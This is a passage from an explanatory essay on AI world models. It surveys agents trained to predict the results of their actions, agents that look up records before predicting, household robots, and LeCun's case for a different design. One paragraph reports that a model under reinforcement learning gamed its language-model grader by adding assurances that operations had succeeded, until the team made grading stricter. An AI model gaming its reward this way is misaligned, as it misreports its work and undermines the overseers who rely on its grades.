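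Predicting that nothing will change is easier, so overall accuracy can overstate a model's ability. *RLVR-World* (2025) took a small model already trained on examples of these games and trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct predictions. Accuracy rose by 34.7 percentage points for actions that left the game unchanged, but by only 8.9 points for actions that changed it. The small model then roughly matched GPT-4 overall, but was still worse at predicting changes.

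In 2024 Hyungjoo Chae and colleagues reported that leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, were also poor at predicting what a click would do to a web page. They gave the example of an agent that keeps buying the same non-refundable flight ticket. They then trained a separate model to describe only what an action would change, rather than reproduce the whole page. An agent chose better actions when it could use these descriptions.

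All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Their failures show what the models of 2024 and 2025 had not learned, but further training could teach them much of it.

### Training on recorded results

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), published in June by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes models trained on more than 10 million records of actions and their results in seven kinds of digital environment, including command lines, web browsers and phones. The models predict the environment's response from the history and the latest action, which can take several steps of reasoning. In one case, a command requested data from a local server and passed the reply to another program. The model had to infer that the server had never started because its software was missing, so the request would return nothing and the second program would report a particular error.

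The team first trained the model to reproduce recorded responses and to reason about them, then used reinforcement learning. Another language model compared each prediction with the real response and graded it, and a program checked some of the predictions exactly. The model soon learned to raise its grades by adding assurances that an operation had gone well, a weakness that rewards from human judges share, so the team had to make the grading stricter.

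The team tested a small model on command-line tasks before and after this reinforcement learning to see whether better prediction helped it act. Its predictions about what would happen next were right 69.9 percent of the time before the training and 78.3 percent after. The share of tasks it completed rose from 33 to 40 percent. The accuracy figures count only the turns in which the model stated a prediction while reasoning, so part of the rise could come from a change in which predictions it made.

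In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the model predicted that the server would choose a delivery route before checking the address, and it went on adjusting routes until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the address check would come first, and it added the list's addresses to those the server accepted. Both versions had run into the same error message, so the difference came from what the model had learned about how the server behaves.

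The training also carried over to other environments. Reinforcement learning on command-line records alone improved the model's predictions about software-engineering tools by 11.5 points out of 100 and about search results by 11.8. The model had therefore learned something more general than how one program formats its output.

In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a larger improvement in a narrower domain. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 497,000 logged runs of machine-learning programs. Given a new program and a description of its data, the model predicted what the program would print, including any error message. It was right for 77.9 percent of 1,700 test programs, compared with 41.1 percent for the better of two much larger models without this training.

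The test programs were new, but they were for the same 17 tasks as the training programs, and familiarity with those tasks explains part of the gap. Always guessing a task's usual score would have come within 5 percent of the program's true score 55 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the better of the two larger models. Predicting crashes is a harder test of whether the small model had learned how programs behave. It predicted the right kind of crash 76 percent of the time, while copying the result of the most similar training program was right 14 percent of the time.

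Other researchers train a model to predict while it acts. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, had a model design molecules and state the properties it expected before a program calculated them. Each attempt earned

$$r=(1-\alpha)\,q+\alpha\,(1-D),$$

where $q$ is the quality of the molecule, $D$ is the error in the prediction and $\alpha$ sets how much the prediction counts. With a limit of 3,000 molecules, the system's best finds scored slightly higher on average than those of six other methods, although only 64 percent of its proposals were valid molecules. The lead was small compared with the variation between runs, and the other methods differed in more than the lack of prediction. A stronger result comes from Shrivastava and others, whose work *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes. They trained an agent to predict the output of its commands while it learned to complete tasks, which roughly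 doubled its success on the same command-line test.

### Looking before predicting

None of this training gives a model the current contents of a particular person's files. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) therefore let the model look up such information before it predicts what an action will do. Their agents work in places such as a company's shared records, where trying out an action could do permanent damage. The agent first simulates a plan, with a language model predicting the response to each step. This model can read the real records but can't change them, and it can run short programs on what it finds.

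They compared this with two alternatives. In one, the model predicted from a description of the surroundings. In the other, a version of Qwen-AgentWorld made the predictions. All three systems in the table used the same small Qwen model or a version trained from it. The figures are the percentages of tasks that succeeded when the agent's chosen plan was actually run, with one simulated plan per task.

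| Tasks | Prediction from a description | Training on recorded results | Looking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service for a shop | 7.0 | 36.8 | 63.2 |
| Everyday apps, easiest level | 17.1 | 17.8 | 40.3 |
| Office work in one application | 11.8 | 60.2 | 61.3 |

In office work with one application, training on recorded results helped almost as much as looking first. In the everyday apps, training made hardly any difference, while looking first more than doubled the success rate. One plausible reason is that these apps hold facts about particular people, which a model can't learn from general experience. Over all tasks and numbers of simulated plans, looking first beat the trained model by an average of 12.4 percentage points. It beat prediction from a description by 40.1 points, but that figure also includes two larger models.

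Looking explains only part of this advantage, because the system could also think in several steps and run programs. Its success rate fell when Li, Inan and colleagues took the programs away. The main comparison doesn't include a model that both trained on recorded results and looked first. Such a model would have more of both kinds of knowledge, and might do better than a model that did only one.

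Much of the benefit comes from being able to choose what to look at next. To predict how a refund request will turn out, a system may have to read the customer's record to find the account, then the account to find the policy, then the policy to find an exception. Li, Inan and colleagues proved that if each item points to one of $K$ others and the answer lies $D$ steps away, a system that follows the pointers needs at most $D+1$ reads. A system that must choose all its reads in advance may need a number of reads that grows with $K^D$. With ten possibilities at each of three steps, the system that follows pointers needs at most 4 reads, while the other has 1,000 possible paths to cover. Clarifying questions have the same advantage in conversation, because the listener can use each answer to choose the next question.

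### What text teaches and what acting adds

Text and feedback both contribute to the gains, but in different ways. PaLM had learned from text alone and could put the steps of a kitchen task in order. In the tests of Qwen-AgentWorld, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 out of 100 and the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.7, so a general model can do about as well without Qwen-AgentWorld's specialized training. But GPT-5.4 had plenty of post-training, which may have included the results of actions, so its score isn't evidence about text-only models.

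Training on recorded results greatly improved predictions for models that started out weaker. The smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 56.4, against 47.7 for the model it was based on, and the gains in predicting what programs print were much larger. These experiments changed both the type and the amount of training, so they don't show exactly how much more a model learns from recorded results than from the same amount of ordinary writing.

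The distinction between text and acting is also less sharp than it sounds. A record of a command and its output is text, and a model can learn from it by predicting the next word. Bender and Koller had the same difficulty classifying unit tests. Such records are valuable because a computer actually ran the commands, so the output doesn't depend on what anyone believed or thought worth mentioning. The model needn't have acted itself to learn from them. Most of the records used to train Qwen-AgentWorld came from other agents, so its training was closer to reading detailed accounts of what others did than to the trial and error that Harnad thinks a learner needs.

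It also matters whether the training text records failures. Ko and colleagues kept failed runs because they expected a model that had seen only successful programs to be worst at predicting the faulty ones, where an agent most needs help. Ordinary writing tends to leave failures out. People publish the program that worked and the recipe that turned out well, and taxi routes similarly contain few pointless turns because drivers avoid them. A model can encounter more mistakes by acting, or by reading the logs of someone who has acted clumsily.

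Models trained in either way still need to observe the present. The Qwen team found that all models did worst at predicting what a search engine would return, with a best score of 37.8 out of 100. Search results depend on what the web contains at the time, which a model may not know even if it knows how search engines work.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

A computer records the exact result of every command, but there is no such record of physical actions in a kitchen. To teach robots what their movements do, developers now train a single network on images, language and movement. The network takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs commands for the robot's arms. SayCan used separate parts for these jobs.

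Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that the first Gemini Robotics model more than doubled the performance of earlier models of this type on a set of tests with unfamiliar objects, instructions and surroundings. A month later, Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model on jobs such as putting dishes in a sink and making a bed, in homes that were not in its training data. After training in about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a model that had trained in that home.

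Physical Intelligence also tested what each part of the training data contributed by leaving it out. Without the images and text from the web, the robot did worse mainly with kinds of object it had never handled. Without data from other robots, it did worse in general. So web data helped it recognize what an instruction referred to, and it learned from records of movement what to do with the object. A robot that can tidy an unfamiliar bedroom can already do far more than SayCan, which picked from a fixed list of skills in a kitchen it had practiced in. Both results date from early 2025, and newer robots may well do better.

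### LeCun's case for a different design

The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks better training won't be enough. He was Meta's chief AI scientist when the company built CICERO, and Meta quotes him calling such an agent "a true breakthrough for cooperative AI". But he has argued for years that language models are the wrong basis for machines that understand the physical world, and he left Meta in late 2025 to build an alternative.

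LeCun argues that by the age of four, a child has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text, and that much of what the child learns this way is so obvious that nobody writes it down. Bisk and colleagues made a similar point about what writers leave out.

Another argument is that a language model is more likely to go wrong the longer its answer gets. If each token has a probability $e$ of introducing an error the model can't recover from, an answer of $n$ tokens avoids such errors with a probability of $(1-e)^n$. When $e$ is 1 percent, an answer of 100 tokens has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding them.

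LeCun's proposed alternative has a separate world model and a planner that searches for actions with good predicted results. The world model doesn't predict words or every pixel of the next image. One network, $E$, turns each image into a compact description, and another, $f$, learns to make

$$\lVert f(E(x_t),a_t)-E(x_{t+1})\rVert$$

as small as possible, where $x_t$ is the present image, $a_t$ the action and $x_{t+1}$ the next image. The compact description can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. In practice the training needs a further safeguard, because a network that gave every image the same description would make the error zero.

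Meta tested a version of this in 2025. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of video, and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in laboratories that were new to it, picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down elsewhere with a success rate of 65 to 80 percent. The task was simple, but the result suggests that a system can learn much about how things move from video, and then needs comparatively little experience to connect this to its own actions.

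The argument about accumulating errors has held up less well. It assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but current models often correct their own mistakes. The Qwen team read 129 of its model's predictions and found 1,347 places where the model wrote "Wait!" to check or revise something. An agent that acts also gets the actual result of each step, so one wrong prediction needn't make the next one wrong. LeCun's worry still applies to long simulations without such checks, as the scores on text games illustrate.

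The argument about data fits the evidence better. Models improved when they learned from the results of actions, and robots needed images and records of movement that text doesn't contain. But most of these gains came without the design that LeCun considers necessary. Qwen-AgentWorld predicts results in words, one token at a time, and π0.5 builds on a model that first learned from pictures and text. Zhu explains that a single model can in principle learn to choose an action, predict its result and work out which action led to a known result, because each task fills in a gap in the same sequence of observations and actions.

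LeCun could reply that command lines are an easy case because their states are already in words, while the state of a rope under tension is not. The robot results don't settle this, since V-JEPA 2 and π0.5 did different tasks after training on very different data. A direct test would train both designs on the same video and robot recordings, then compare their predictions of what will happen when the robot pulls a rope it has never pulled before.
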